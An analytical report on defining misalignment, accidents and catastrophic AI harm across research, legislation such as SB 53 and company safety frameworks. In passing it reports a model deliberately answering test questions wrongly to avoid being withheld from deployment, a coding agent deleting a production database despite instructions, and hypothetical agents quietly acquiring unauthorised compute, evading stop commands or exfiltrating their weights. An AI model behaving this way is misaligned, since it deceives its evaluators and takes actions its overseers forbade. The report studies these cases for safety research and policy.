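# Defining catastrophic and unwanted AI failures for alignment research

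## What a definition of failure has to do

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as people intend, but they disagree about which kinds of behaviour to prevent. Some count anything a system does that its user objects to as a failure. Others count only malice, or only harm on the scale of a disaster, or only attempts by a system to gain power. Because these definitions cover different events, they lead to different research, test results and laws.

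### Agents, training and unintended aims

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, with little or no human supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on advanced AI, explains that developers build an agent by taking a general-purpose model, the kind that answers questions in a chatbot, and surrounding it with software ("scaffolding") that gives it a memory, a web browser and the means to run code. A user types in a goal, and the agent makes a plan, takes an action, reads the result and plans again. The whole sequence of its actions on one task is its trajectory. Unlike a chatbot, whose bad advice a person still has to act on, an agent with permission to delete files can delete them itself.

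The model inside the agent is a neural network, a large set of numbers (its weights) that turn an input into an output. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. They first train the network on a large amount of text, images and other data, and then refine it, often through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many outputs, each output gets a score called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring kinds of output become more common. The reward can come from people's judgements of the outputs or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

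A reward is a stand-in for what the developers want, and it can be wrong. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues recount, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. Researchers call this goal misspecification. A system can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is right, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Another team trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot, because going to the coin and going to that spot had earned the same reward throughout training.

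Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, traces the worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

In this report, unwanted behaviour is any behaviour that the relevant people (the developer, the user or the affected public) did not want, whatever its size or cause. Misalignment is unwanted behaviour that comes from what the system is pursuing, as with the agent that went to the empty spot, rather than from a lack of skill or information. Malfunction is harm from plain error or breakdown, and misuse is harm that a person intentionally uses an AI system to cause. A failure is catastrophic when its harm passes a stated threshold of size, irreversibility or both. Usage in the literature is looser. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, count loss of control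 among the risks from malfunctions. In loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and people can regain it only at extreme cost or not at all.

### What people use a definition for

A researcher choosing what to work on needs a problem defined precisely enough that colleagues can tell whether a proposed solution solves it. In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano explains how he chose one. He wanted to find a good objective for training, but that goal was too vague, so he replaced it with a special case. In a low-stakes setting, no small number of decisions matters much, so developers can correct errors by retraining before anything irreversible happens. He reasons that solving the special case would be progress, and that if he gets stuck on it, he would probably have got stuck on the full problem anyway. He splits alignment roughly into low stakes and handling catastrophes,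 and he starts with low stakes partly because he knows how to define it and does not quite know how to formulate a catastrophe.

A definition with a clean boundary leaves things out, which affects what people conclude. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano discusses a risk of about 10% from alignment failures, which is lower than many people worried about AI would estimate. He explains that his "slightly narrow conception" of the alignment problem leaves out most of what people normally worry about. Two people who define failure differently can therefore give very different probabilities of disaster while agreeing on the facts.

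Evaluators also need a definition that different raters will apply in the same way. In an evaluation, researchers run a system on set tasks and label what it does, using human raters or a second language model as the judge. If two raters apply the same definition to the same trajectory and choose different labels, the measured failure rate depends on the raters as well as the system. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which equals 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

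Published kappas range from very good to poor. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators labeled 2,264 single actions by computer-using agents as aligned or as one of three predefined kinds of misaligned action, and reached a kappa of 0.84. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators read the same policy document and judged whether an agent had complied with it over a whole conversation. They gave the same verdict 74% of the time, but both answered "compliant" so often that they would have agreed roughly 63% of the time by chance, so the kappa was only 0.306.

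Raters who labelled conversations between agents for *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) did no better, with kappas of 0.27 and 0.14 on the two parts of the task. Some of the trouble came from the wording of a question that asked whether an agent had offered to change its proposal. The automatic scorer counted an offer at any point in the conversation, as the question literally required, while the human raters stopped counting once the other agent had turned the proposal down. The studies used different material, so the gap between 0.84 and 0.14 can't be attributed to the type of task alone. But it fits the expectation that people agree more readily when they sort single actions into a short list of fixed categories than when they judge the meaning of a long exchange.

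The same raters also agree less on some questions than on others. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two researchers labeled 100 breakdowns between programmers and coding agents. They agreed 92% of the time on whether the breakdown had been resolved, 71% on how severe the damage was, and 65% on what caused it. These are raw percentages, not corrected for chance agreement. The lower agreement on severity and cause matters because most definitions of catastrophe depend on severity, and the term misalignment depends on cause.

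Legislators and regulators need a line they can enforce. Courts must be able to establish from evidence whether a company crossed it, and companies must be able to know in advance where it is. Großmann points out that negligence law judges an act by what people could have known at the time, and he wants alignment judged the same way. Otherwise, almost any harmful result can be relabelled "unintended" afterwards, and misalignment becomes a "catch-all explanation for failure". He imagines an AI system that invents the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, a test based on outcomes would classify that system as misaligned in retrospect, even though it did what people wanted by the standards of 2000.

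His argument gives a reason not to infer misalignment from harm, but legislators can still regulate harm. They sometimes make companies pay for damage regardless of fault, and such a rule requires only a way to measure the damage. But Bengio and colleagues report that it remains difficult to say when a model is likely enough to undermine human control to justify mandatory safeguards. They also report that liability is difficult to assign where many agents interact and nobody can tell when or how the failure occurred. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer for policymakers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno proposes a more modest first step of creating common templates, so that laboratories and agencies classify and report misaligned behaviour in the same way.

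One definition will rarely serve all three purposes. A theorist can define failure by the goal a system is actually pursuing, but raters have to guess at that goal and a court may be unable to establish it. A regulator can define failure by deaths or losses, but that is little help to a researcher who wants to catch the fault before anybody is hurt.

### Five choices, and three cases that divide them

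Consider three invented cases.

- A clumsy agent, told to tidy a hospital's database, deletes the patients' records.
- A capable agent quietly acquires spare computing power that nobody gave it, and harms nobody.
- A thousand trading agents, each obeying its owner's instructions, crash a market.

Whether these are failures depends first on whose wishes count. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as conflict with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, "depending on the context". The trading agents did what their owners asked, so they did not fail by that standard, but the savers who lost their pensions would say they did.

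A definition of catastrophe also has to set a threshold for the amount of harm, measured in deaths, money or some other unit. Lost records might mean an afternoon of retyping for a hospital, or they might lead to patients' deaths. The spare computing power case falls below any such threshold.

Harms of the same size can also differ in whether people can undo them. If the hospital kept a backup, its staff can restore the records by evening, but otherwise the histories are lost permanently. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) calls the most extreme cases existential risks, meaning catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or a permanent dystopia.

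A further choice is whether failure requires power-seeking. Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and power-seeking means acting to gain or keep that ability partly because of what it makes possible. Of the three cases, only the agent with the spare computing power might qualify, since computing power is useful for nearly any goal. It is the only case with no victims, but someone who fears a takeover will find it the most alarming.

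Finally, a definition can apply to one system or to many together. An auditor who examined each of the thousand trading agents separately would pass them all. Großmann argues that the problem is general, because systems that are each aligned can still form a harmful collective, and an aligned collective can still do damage once it interacts with human institutions and their incentives.

Different answers to these questions produce different verdicts on the same three cases:

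| What counts as a failure | Hospital records | Spare computing power | Market crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything that anyone affected did not want | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anything the user did not want | Yes | Yes | No |
| Behaviour that comes from an aim nobody intended | No | Yes | No |
| Harm above a stated line, whatever the cause | If the line is low enough | No | Yes, if the losses are large enough |
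| Severe harm from one power-seeking system | No | No | No |

### Too wide and too narrow

The definition in the top row of the table covers all three cases, but it also covers every typing error and badly formatted spreadsheet. Tang and colleagues used a similarly broad definition. They counted as misalignment any breakdown that drew a correction or complaint from the programmer, and found 16,118 episodes in 20,574 real working sessions. In one typical misunderstanding, a programmer who wanted numbered pages asked for pagination, and the agent built an endlessly scrolling page. Of all the episodes, 90.50% wasted the programmer's effort and reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage to any system. This definition suits a study of friction at work. If it were used to define what alignment research exists to prevent, it would make the serious cases hard to find among the trivial ones.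 It would also miss some serious cases, because it counts only breakdowns that someone has reacted to. An agent that quietly gathered computing power would not appear in the data until somebody noticed.

Numerical cut-offs can also be too wide, which is harder to notice. Researchers have found that a little further training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They call this emergent misalignment. To measure it, they commonly have a second model score each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and alignment, and they count an answer as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that when models were trained on harmless data about aesthetic preferences, this procedure counted 5.88% of their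 coherent answers as misaligned, compared with a published 4.01% for training on deliberately misaligned code. Harmless data may really corrupt a model this much, but it is at least as likely that the cut-off includes answers that are merely odd, and the rate alone is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

A broad label also groups unlike failures together. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user, after further training on thirteen datasets. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate misbehaved in quite different ways. Musheno makes the same complaint for policymakers in the CSIS primer, where the everyday sense of misalignment covers everything from a chatbot that advises walking to the car wash to a system that deceives its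 overseers.

The bottom row of the table has the opposite fault because it misses all three cases. Narrow definitions usually have a good reason behind them. To get a label strict enough to trust, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) counts only answers that show malicious intent to harm or control humans or that promote illegal or unethical acts. It explicitly excludes a model's expressing a desire for more power, because this is undesirable in an assistant but neither malicious nor illegal. The label gives few false alarms, but it misses a remark that someone worried about takeover would most want to hear about.

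A narrow definition does more harm when the failures are catastrophic. Hendrycks and colleagues identify four sources of AI catastrophe: malicious use, competitive races that push companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AIs that escape human control. They discuss power-seeking by AI systems under rogue AIs, and they compare organisational accidents to Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle disaster, neither of which involved a machine pursuing a goal of its own. Malicious use can reasonably be left to the people who work on misuse, but a definition that requires power-seeking also excludes accidents and races, however many people they kill. A researcher who studies rogue systems may accept those exclusions in order to have a well-defined problem, but a safety regulator who used the same definition would have no rule for an AI accident comparable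 to Chernobyl.

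## Deciding which behaviour counts as unwanted

Failure can be defined by what a system was trying to do or by what happened as a result. The two definitions usually cover the same cases, but they differ when a system is trying to help and the outcome is terrible anyway. Researchers disagree about whether to call that misalignment.

### Trying to do what the operator wants

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Paul Christiano calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compares the system to a human assistant who is trying as hard as they can. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, or miss a harmful side effect because they don't know some fact, and still be aligned. "Aligned" describes the assistant's motives, so knowing more would make them better at the job without making them more aligned.

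Suppose the assistant buys apples because it thinks H likes them, when H really prefers oranges. Christiano counts this as aligned, because the assistant was trying to do what H wanted but was wrong about what that was. Philosophers call this the de dicto reading of "trying to do what H wants". On the de re reading, the assistant would have to be trying to do the particular thing H wants, which is to buy oranges, so it would fail. Christiano thinks the de re reading is defensible, but he likes it less because it includes many problems that are less urgent and probably need different techniques.

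He calls his definition "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and the objective used in training doesn't settle it. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but few people try to have as many descendants as possible. He finds "what H wants" even harder to pin down. The clear cases are extreme, like the one he describes on the podcast AXRP (2021), in which a system wants there to be a lot of paperclips in the long run while humanity wants to flourish.

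### When a well-meaning system does something terrible

Under the widest alternative definition, a system is aligned only if running it leads to good long-term outcomes. Christiano objects that alignment research would then include almost all work on existential risk. For example, physicists studying whether a high-energy experiment could destroy the world would be doing alignment research, since an AI system might need their results to avoid running that experiment.

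He put a list of borderline cases to Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who preferred a wider definition. In one, an AI system deciding how hard to fight for its operators' values accepts a risk of extinction that they would reject on reflection. In another, someone credibly threatens to blow up the world unless the system hands something over, and it gives in even though people would later judge that it should have refused. In a third, the system runs simulations under competitive pressure, and the simulated minds suffer enough for people to call the result a catastrophe.

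Christiano answered that none of these is an alignment failure. People would face the same dilemmas without AI, and the techniques for resolving them probably have little to do with those for building an AI system that won't kill its operators.

Another participant, zhukeepa, had classified every case on the list as an alignment failure. He worried that a system trying to do the right thing would make a mistake of this kind by default, so it would be safe only if it knew to consult people before any high-impact action. Christiano replied that knowing when to consult people takes little sophistication. He argued that it may be extremely difficult to decide whether to sign a permanently binding agreement, but it is easy to notice that such an agreement is a big deal. Wei Dai questioned this reply because a system could be brilliant in some areas and stupid in others.

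Evidence from current systems partly supports Dai's view. Musheno notes in the CSIS primer that models can improve rapidly at coding and mathematics while remaining unreliable at tasks that need social judgement. But only a system with very uneven abilities would fail to recognise that its operators would want to hear about a risk of extinction. Christiano's reply is more convincing for obviously momentous cases than for harms nobody has thought to look for, such as the suffering of simulated minds.

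Dai also asked how badly a system could misjudge its operator's values before it no longer counted as trying to satisfy them. Christiano had no formal answer, but he distinguished moral errors, such as failing to notice that simulated suffering matters, from misalignment, such as secretly plotting to kill everyone. The secrecy shows that the system knows people would object. He accepted that an aligned system could technically kill everyone by mistake, and thought that any sensible definition would allow this.

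The main drawback of intent alignment is that a system can be aligned in this sense and still be unsafe. Dai warned that readers who equate the two could make serious policy errors. The advantage is that researchers can work on the problem without first settling ethics or physics. The outcome-based definition covers every disaster, but it gives engineers no indication of what to fix.

Bensinger's own definition falls between the two. He sees the task as using advanced AI for at least some ambitious purposes without inadvertently causing anything terrible, as judged by the operator's explicit or implicit preferences. The system should fail gracefully when its developers haven't foreseen a problem. This definition covers more of the dangerous mistakes, but it makes alignment depend partly on competence, so we can no longer infer from a failure that something is wrong with the system's aims.

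It is simplest to keep a separate word for each idea, and to call the well-meaning disaster unwanted behaviour but not misalignment.

### Accidents and unintended goals

An earlier definition starts from the designer's purpose. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from machine learning systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) quotes a fuller wording, in which a designer had some task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produced "harmful and unexpected results". This definition excludes an agent that quietly gathers spare computing power but hurts nobody. It also excludes a system whose designers foresaw the harm and went ahead.

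The word "accident" can also suggest that the system malfunctioned. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "accidental" for unintended harm, but warns that a system can cause such harm by carrying out its assigned task effectively. This happens when designers have misspecified the goal, so that optimising their stated criterion can select behaviour they would not accept. Other accidents come from poor execution, where the system is bad at meeting a sound criterion.

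*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) makes a similar distinction for systems that behave well in training and badly afterwards. In goal misgeneralisation, the system competently pursues the wrong goal, like the agent that went to the coin's old spot. In capability misgeneralisation, it becomes incompetent in the new situation.

The two faults need different fixes. Ngo and colleagues imagine a system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts each action's results and one that scores them. Better predictions should reduce incompetence, but if the scoring is biased, they can make things worse because the system gets better at reaching the wrong result.

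"The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" describes alignment as ensuring that AI systems pursue goals that match human values or interests. Identifying a system's goal is difficult. The paper defines an internally represented goal as a set of outcomes that a system favours and consistently uses to choose its behaviour, by predicting whether those outcomes will follow. It leaves open how far existing networks that were not built to plan do this implicitly. An evaluator can therefore have good evidence of harmful behaviour but much weaker evidence of a misaligned goal.

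### Google DeepMind's test

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, try to avoid this difficulty. The paper sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match skilled people across a wide range of mental work. It divides the risks according to what would prevent them:

- Misuse: a user intentionally has the system cause harm, against the developer's intent.
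- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing that its outputs would do so.
- Structural risks: harm arises from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

A real case can belong to several groups at once. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its weights out of the company.

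The definition of misalignment depends on the word "knowingly", so Shah and colleagues replace that word with a more exact test. Behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm "for intrinsic reasons that the system designers would not endorse". A reason is intrinsic if the system could in principle predict it, so it must be present in the system or its training process. The system doesn't have to be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the network's internal activity, to detect it. An extrinsic reason lies in the system's surroundings. For example, if a chatbot tells a joke about death and has no information that the user is at a funeral, the joke is a mistake rather than misalignment.

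Under this test, a good deal of behaviour that intent alignment might excuse counts as misaligned. Shah and colleagues describe a system trained to trade shares, which is rewarded for profit and penalised for insider trading only when someone detects it. The training might produce a system that "honestly believes" its fraudulent trades are legitimate. Christiano allows an aligned system to make moral errors, so he could perhaps call this one aligned. Shah and colleagues call it misaligned because the reason for the harm is in the training. They also include behaviour that requires no plan or ill will, such as a loan-approval model marking down applicants from minority groups, or an assistant praising or criticising an argument depending on whether the user likes it.

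The boundary between misalignment and mistakes is less clear. They class an AI system's advice to add glue to make cheese stick to pizza, which came from taking a sarcastic post seriously, as a mistake. But failing to recognise sarcasm is a weakness of the system, so a strict reader could call the reason intrinsic. They also say that mistakes come from a lack of capability or information. By that standard, the glue advice is a mistake because the system wasn't capable enough to see the problem, and the biased loan decision is misalignment because greater capability alone would not remove the bias.

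The test is attractive to evaluators because it lets them assess misalignment on a given input by examining the model. To assess the other three risks, they need to know how people are using the system. The paper then sets mistakes aside, on the grounds that ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from human error extremely unlikely. It names two exceptions, military uses and AI research that produces a dangerous technology without anyone recognising the danger. This is a reasonable way to divide up research, but a regulator who copied the paper's scope would have no rule for either exception.

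### Whose wishes count

These definitions refer to different people. Christiano's refers to the operator, Amodei and colleagues' to the designer, and Shah and colleagues' to the developer. Ngo and colleagues measure goals against widespread human preferences, such as a preference for honesty. In the CSIS primer, Musheno calls a system misaligned when its behaviour diverges from what its "developers or users intended".

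Defining misalignment as divergence from what the developer or the user intended causes trouble when the two disagree. If a user asks a chatbot how to make a bomb, refusing goes against the user's intent and answering goes against the developer's, so the system counts as misaligned whatever it does.

Judging behaviour only by what the user wants would miss misuse. An assistant that obediently helps someone build a bomb succeeds by that user's standard. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that an AGI aligned with human goals would still create a substantial risk of catastrophe, because people could misuse it. It also argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this risk, although other approaches could in principle avoid doing so. A definition that classed harm from misuse as misalignment would point researchers to the wrong fix.

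A definition therefore needs an order of priority, set before anyone looks at the results. The most practical order puts the developer's published limits first and the user's instructions second, within those limits. If neither covers a case, the system should act on its best guess about what the user wants, or ask. Christiano suggests that an aligned system would decide whether to ask by weighing how important the decision is, how confident the system is and how annoying the question would be. Under this order, the refusal to explain bomb-making is wanted behaviour, and an agent clearly fails if it deletes files after its user has told it not to.

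This order works badly when the developer intends harm. Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as going against the developer's intent, so a system that hurts people because its developer built it to do so is neither. They don't claim that their four groups cover everything. Bensinger conceded that his own definition has the same weakness, since it would be too easy to satisfy if developers wanted to destroy the world.

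A regulator has to guard against such developers, and against careless ones, so a legal definition needs to include the wishes of the affected public. This makes the definition vague, because the public has not written its wishes down. An evaluator testing a product can usually use the developer's written policy instead, though raters may still disagree about what the policy requires.

### A bill that would count a software bug

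Legal drafting shows how easily a definition becomes too broad. U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. The bill would require the Department of Energy to test the most advanced AI systems, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and collect data on how likely each is to cause an "adverse AI incident". One kind of adverse incident is a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines in seven clauses.

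Suppose a clinic uses a scheduling assistant built on one of these systems. The staff have told it never to book patients before nine. When the clocks go back in autumn, a fault in the code that converts times puts the first appointments at eight. A few patients find the door locked, and a programmer fixes the fault that morning.

| The system... | Does the scheduling bug qualify? |
|---|---|
| (A) behaves contrary to its instruction or programming | Yes, it broke an instruction |
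| (B) deviates from rules that people set | Yes |
| (C) alters rules or safety constraints without authorisation | No |
| (D) operates beyond its intended scope | Arguably, since it booked hours that it was meant to leave alone |
| (E) pursues goals other than the intended ones | No |
| (F) subverts oversight or shutdown | No |
| (G) otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity" | No |

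The clauses are joined by "or", so meeting one is enough, and the bug meets at least two. Only the last clause mentions harm. Arguing that the fault was in ordinary code rather than the model would not help the company, because the bill defines an AI system to include any "model, program, or tool" in the field.

The bill would fine companies at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part in the testing programme or for deploying an advanced system without taking part, but not for having a loss-of-control scenario. A testing programme can reasonably cover a wide range of behaviour, since its purpose is to find out what happens. But the department would also have to use the results to recommend permanent federal rules to Congress, and an incident count that mixed late-opening clinics with systems resisting shutdown would be a poor basis for them. The proposal is still only a bill. Legisletter's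 tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists the latest action as the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for Apollo Research, quote the clause among several competing definitions of loss of control. They warn that without a workable definition, people will "cry wolf" over events that fall short of loss of control, which could make the real threat look speculative.

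It would be better to leave the definition's causes broad and add a condition about the result, such as serious harm or real difficulty in regaining control. This would exclude the scheduling bug but still cover a bug that caused a power grid failure nobody could stop. Keeping only the clauses about unintended goals and subverted oversight would exclude both. That would be too narrow if, as Stix and colleagues expect, either misalignment or what they call "pure malfunctions" could set off a loss of control. They also expect that malfunctions might still occur occasionally even if researchers solved alignment.

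### Three questions to ask about a failure

If a person asked for the harm, it is misuse. For other unwanted behaviour, three questions usually separate misalignment from malfunction.

1. Did the system have the skill to do better? Evaluators can run similar tasks and see whether it ever succeeds. Success shows that the skill is there, but failure is weaker evidence. The CSIS primer describes a model that read, during a chemistry test, that it would not be deployed if it scored too well, and reasoned that it should get some answers wrong on purpose.
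2. Did it have the information? Evaluators can supply the missing fact and run the task again. If the chatbot drops the joke once it knows about the funeral, the first joke was a mistake.
3. What was it pursuing? Evaluators can change the situation so that the intended aim and the suspected one lead to different actions, as the researchers did when they moved the coin.

The clumsy agent that deleted a hospital's records lacked skill, so its error is a malfunction. The agent that quietly acquired computing power had the skill and presumably knew that nobody had given it permission, so we need to examine its aim. The well-meaning system that accepts too high a risk of extinction lacks judgement, which is a kind of skill, so its failure is catastrophic but not a case of misalignment.

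Real cases can be harder to classify. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped a company's production database despite an explicit instruction to make no changes. The system had been given the instruction, so it didn't lack information. It may have put finishing the task ahead of obeying, which would be misalignment, or it may have lost track of the instruction, which would be a lack of skill. The deletion is consistent with both explanations, so the accurate label is unwanted behaviour of unknown cause until someone reruns the task or finds the answer in the logs.

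## Choosing how much harm counts as catastrophic

Adding a condition about serious harm would keep the clinic's scheduling bug out of a legal definition, but someone would then have to decide how much harm is serious. California's legislators did so in SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models. The state enacted it on September 29, 2025, the same day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their federal bill. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk", which it defines with two numbers and a list of causes.

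### California's line: 50 people or $1 billion

In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to one of two results. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or the damage to property exceeds $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

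- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Serious injuries count the same as deaths, so an incident that seriously injures 51 people meets the threshold, while one that kills 50 and injures nobody else does not. Some financial losses don't count. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, explains that a fall in share prices is not a loss of property. If a thousand trading agents crashed the stock market, most of the losses would therefore fall outside the definition, however large.

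Suppose a utility uses an agent built on one of these models to schedule repairs on its electricity network. The agent switches off the wrong line, and the overload burns out transformers and starts fires in two factories. Thirty people die, nobody else is seriously hurt, and the property damage comes to $2 billion.

The death toll is too low for SB 53, but the property damage is high enough, and either is sufficient. The verdict then depends on how the event happened:

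| What happened that night | Is the cause on California's list? |
|---|---|
| The agent misread a sensor while staff were supervising it | No |
| The agent evaded an engineer's command to stop | Yes |
| A criminal attacked the network, using a model for advice and directing every step | No, because a person directed the attack |
| A model attacked the network with nobody overseeing it | Yes |

The answer in the first row would still be "no" if the misread sensor had killed 3,000 people. It might still be "no" without the supervisors, since a careless mistake by a person is rarely murder or assault. The law's opening findings mention malfunctions as a source of catastrophic risk, but its list of causes leaves out plain accidents. A regulator who wants to cover them would need to expand the list or remove it.

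### The words around the numbers

"Materially contribute" means that the model needn't be the only cause, so the event could still qualify if old circuit breakers made the fires worse. But the law excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. It also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind.

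The word "foreseeable" has a similar effect to the negligence standard that Großmann recommends. The drawback is that AI systems sometimes fail in ways nobody has anticipated, so the definition is most likely to exclude the first disaster of a new kind.

Under the "single incident" clause, a prosecutor can't add up a year of unrelated accidents, but the clause also excludes harm that many systems each do in small amounts. The law doesn't define "incident". If the agent caused a fire on each of three consecutive nights, each costing $400 million, the total would exceed the threshold only if the fires counted as one incident.

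Lawful activity of the federal government is exempt whatever the death toll. The law requires California's Department of Technology to review several definitions every year, including which models and developers the law covers, but not the severity threshold. Inflation will gradually lower the threshold's dollar figure in real terms. At 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years would be worth about $740 million in today's money.

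### The companies' lines

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much higher threshold. It covers "severe harm", which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Economic damage is broader than property damage and would presumably include a market crash.

OpenAI uses this line to decide what to test. Its staff work out how a model could cause harm on that scale, identify the abilities it would need, and check for those abilities before release. For example, one threshold in biology is the ability to help an expert develop a new threat comparable to the most serious known agents, which could cause millions of deaths. Besides being severe, a risk must meet four other conditions for OpenAI to track it closely. It must be plausible, measurable, and new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and the harm must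 be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. OpenAI was still applying it on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra had reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity.

For legal compliance, OpenAI has a second document with a lower threshold. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) announced on May 28, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. This is close to California's wording but omits serious injuries. An incident with 30 deaths, 25 serious injuries and little property damage would meet the law's threshold but not the framework's. OpenAI could still count the incident, because the framework says only that its definition "includes"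 such risks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, but doesn't give a number. It leaves the thresholds in laws such as SB 53 to separate compliance documents. It is more specific about new chemical and biological weapons, where it focuses on events at least as bad as COVID-19.

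A plain meaning is flexible, but outsiders can't easily check whether a company has applied it consistently. Companies can also change their policies without a legislative vote. Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, according to its version history page (Anthropic, 2026).

A lower threshold for catastrophic harm doesn't necessarily bring stronger duties. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its main policy and has no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company.

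### A trillion dollars, and the loss of the future

Researchers who study the risk of an AI takeover set even higher thresholds. The fourth of six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is that some AI systems will seek power in unintended and "high-impact" ways because of problems with their objectives. Carlsmith suggests that high-impact could mean more than $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars, done by the systems "collectively". The damage doesn't have to occur in a "single incident", but it must result from this kind of power-seeking.

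In Carlsmith's argument, the trillion dollars of damage comes before a worse outcome. His fifth premise is that the power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, and his sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe. He takes that term from the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Like the existential risks that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, this could include a permanent dystopia as well as extinction. Whether an event meets the definition therefore depends on what humanity could still achieve afterwards, so a death toll can't settle the question.

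"Potential" is hard to define precisely. If it means the best future still open to humanity, a permanent tyranny might leave it intact, because, as Carlsmith points out, a totalitarian regime could always choose a very good future, in the same sense that he could choose to jump out of a window. Potential could instead mean the expected value of the future, which weights each possible future by how likely it is, but then merely learning that the universe is smaller than we thought could count as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith leaves the problem unsolved and invites readers to substitute their own definition.

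Values also affect whether an outcome counts as catastrophic. Carlsmith accepts that someone who expected AI systems to create a good future might see their takeover as much less of a loss.

The table below applies each line to the electricity failure, in the version where the agent evades a command to stop.

| Line | Date | Key wording | Does the event qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in AGORA's copy | Enacted September 29, 2025 | "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or over $1 billion "in damage to, or loss of, property" | Yes, on property damage, if the risk was foreseeable |
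| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 28, 2026 | "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages or losses" | Yes, on property damage |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | April 15, 2025 | "death or grave injury of thousands of people", or economic damage of "hundreds of billions of dollars" | No |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | No |
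| Carlsmith, high-impact failure | April 2021 | "collectively causing >$1 trillion dollars of damage" | Not alone, but just over 500 such events would, if they came from power-seeking |
| Carlsmith, existential catastrophe | April 2021, following Ord (2020) | "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" | No |

The fire meets the damage threshold in OpenAI's legal framework but not the one in its other document. The property damage is twice what the legal framework requires, but only about a hundredth of $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" could mean. A reader who sees only that OpenAI has assessed a model for "catastrophic" or "severe" harm therefore needs to know which document the company used.

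### Arguments for a low line and for a high one

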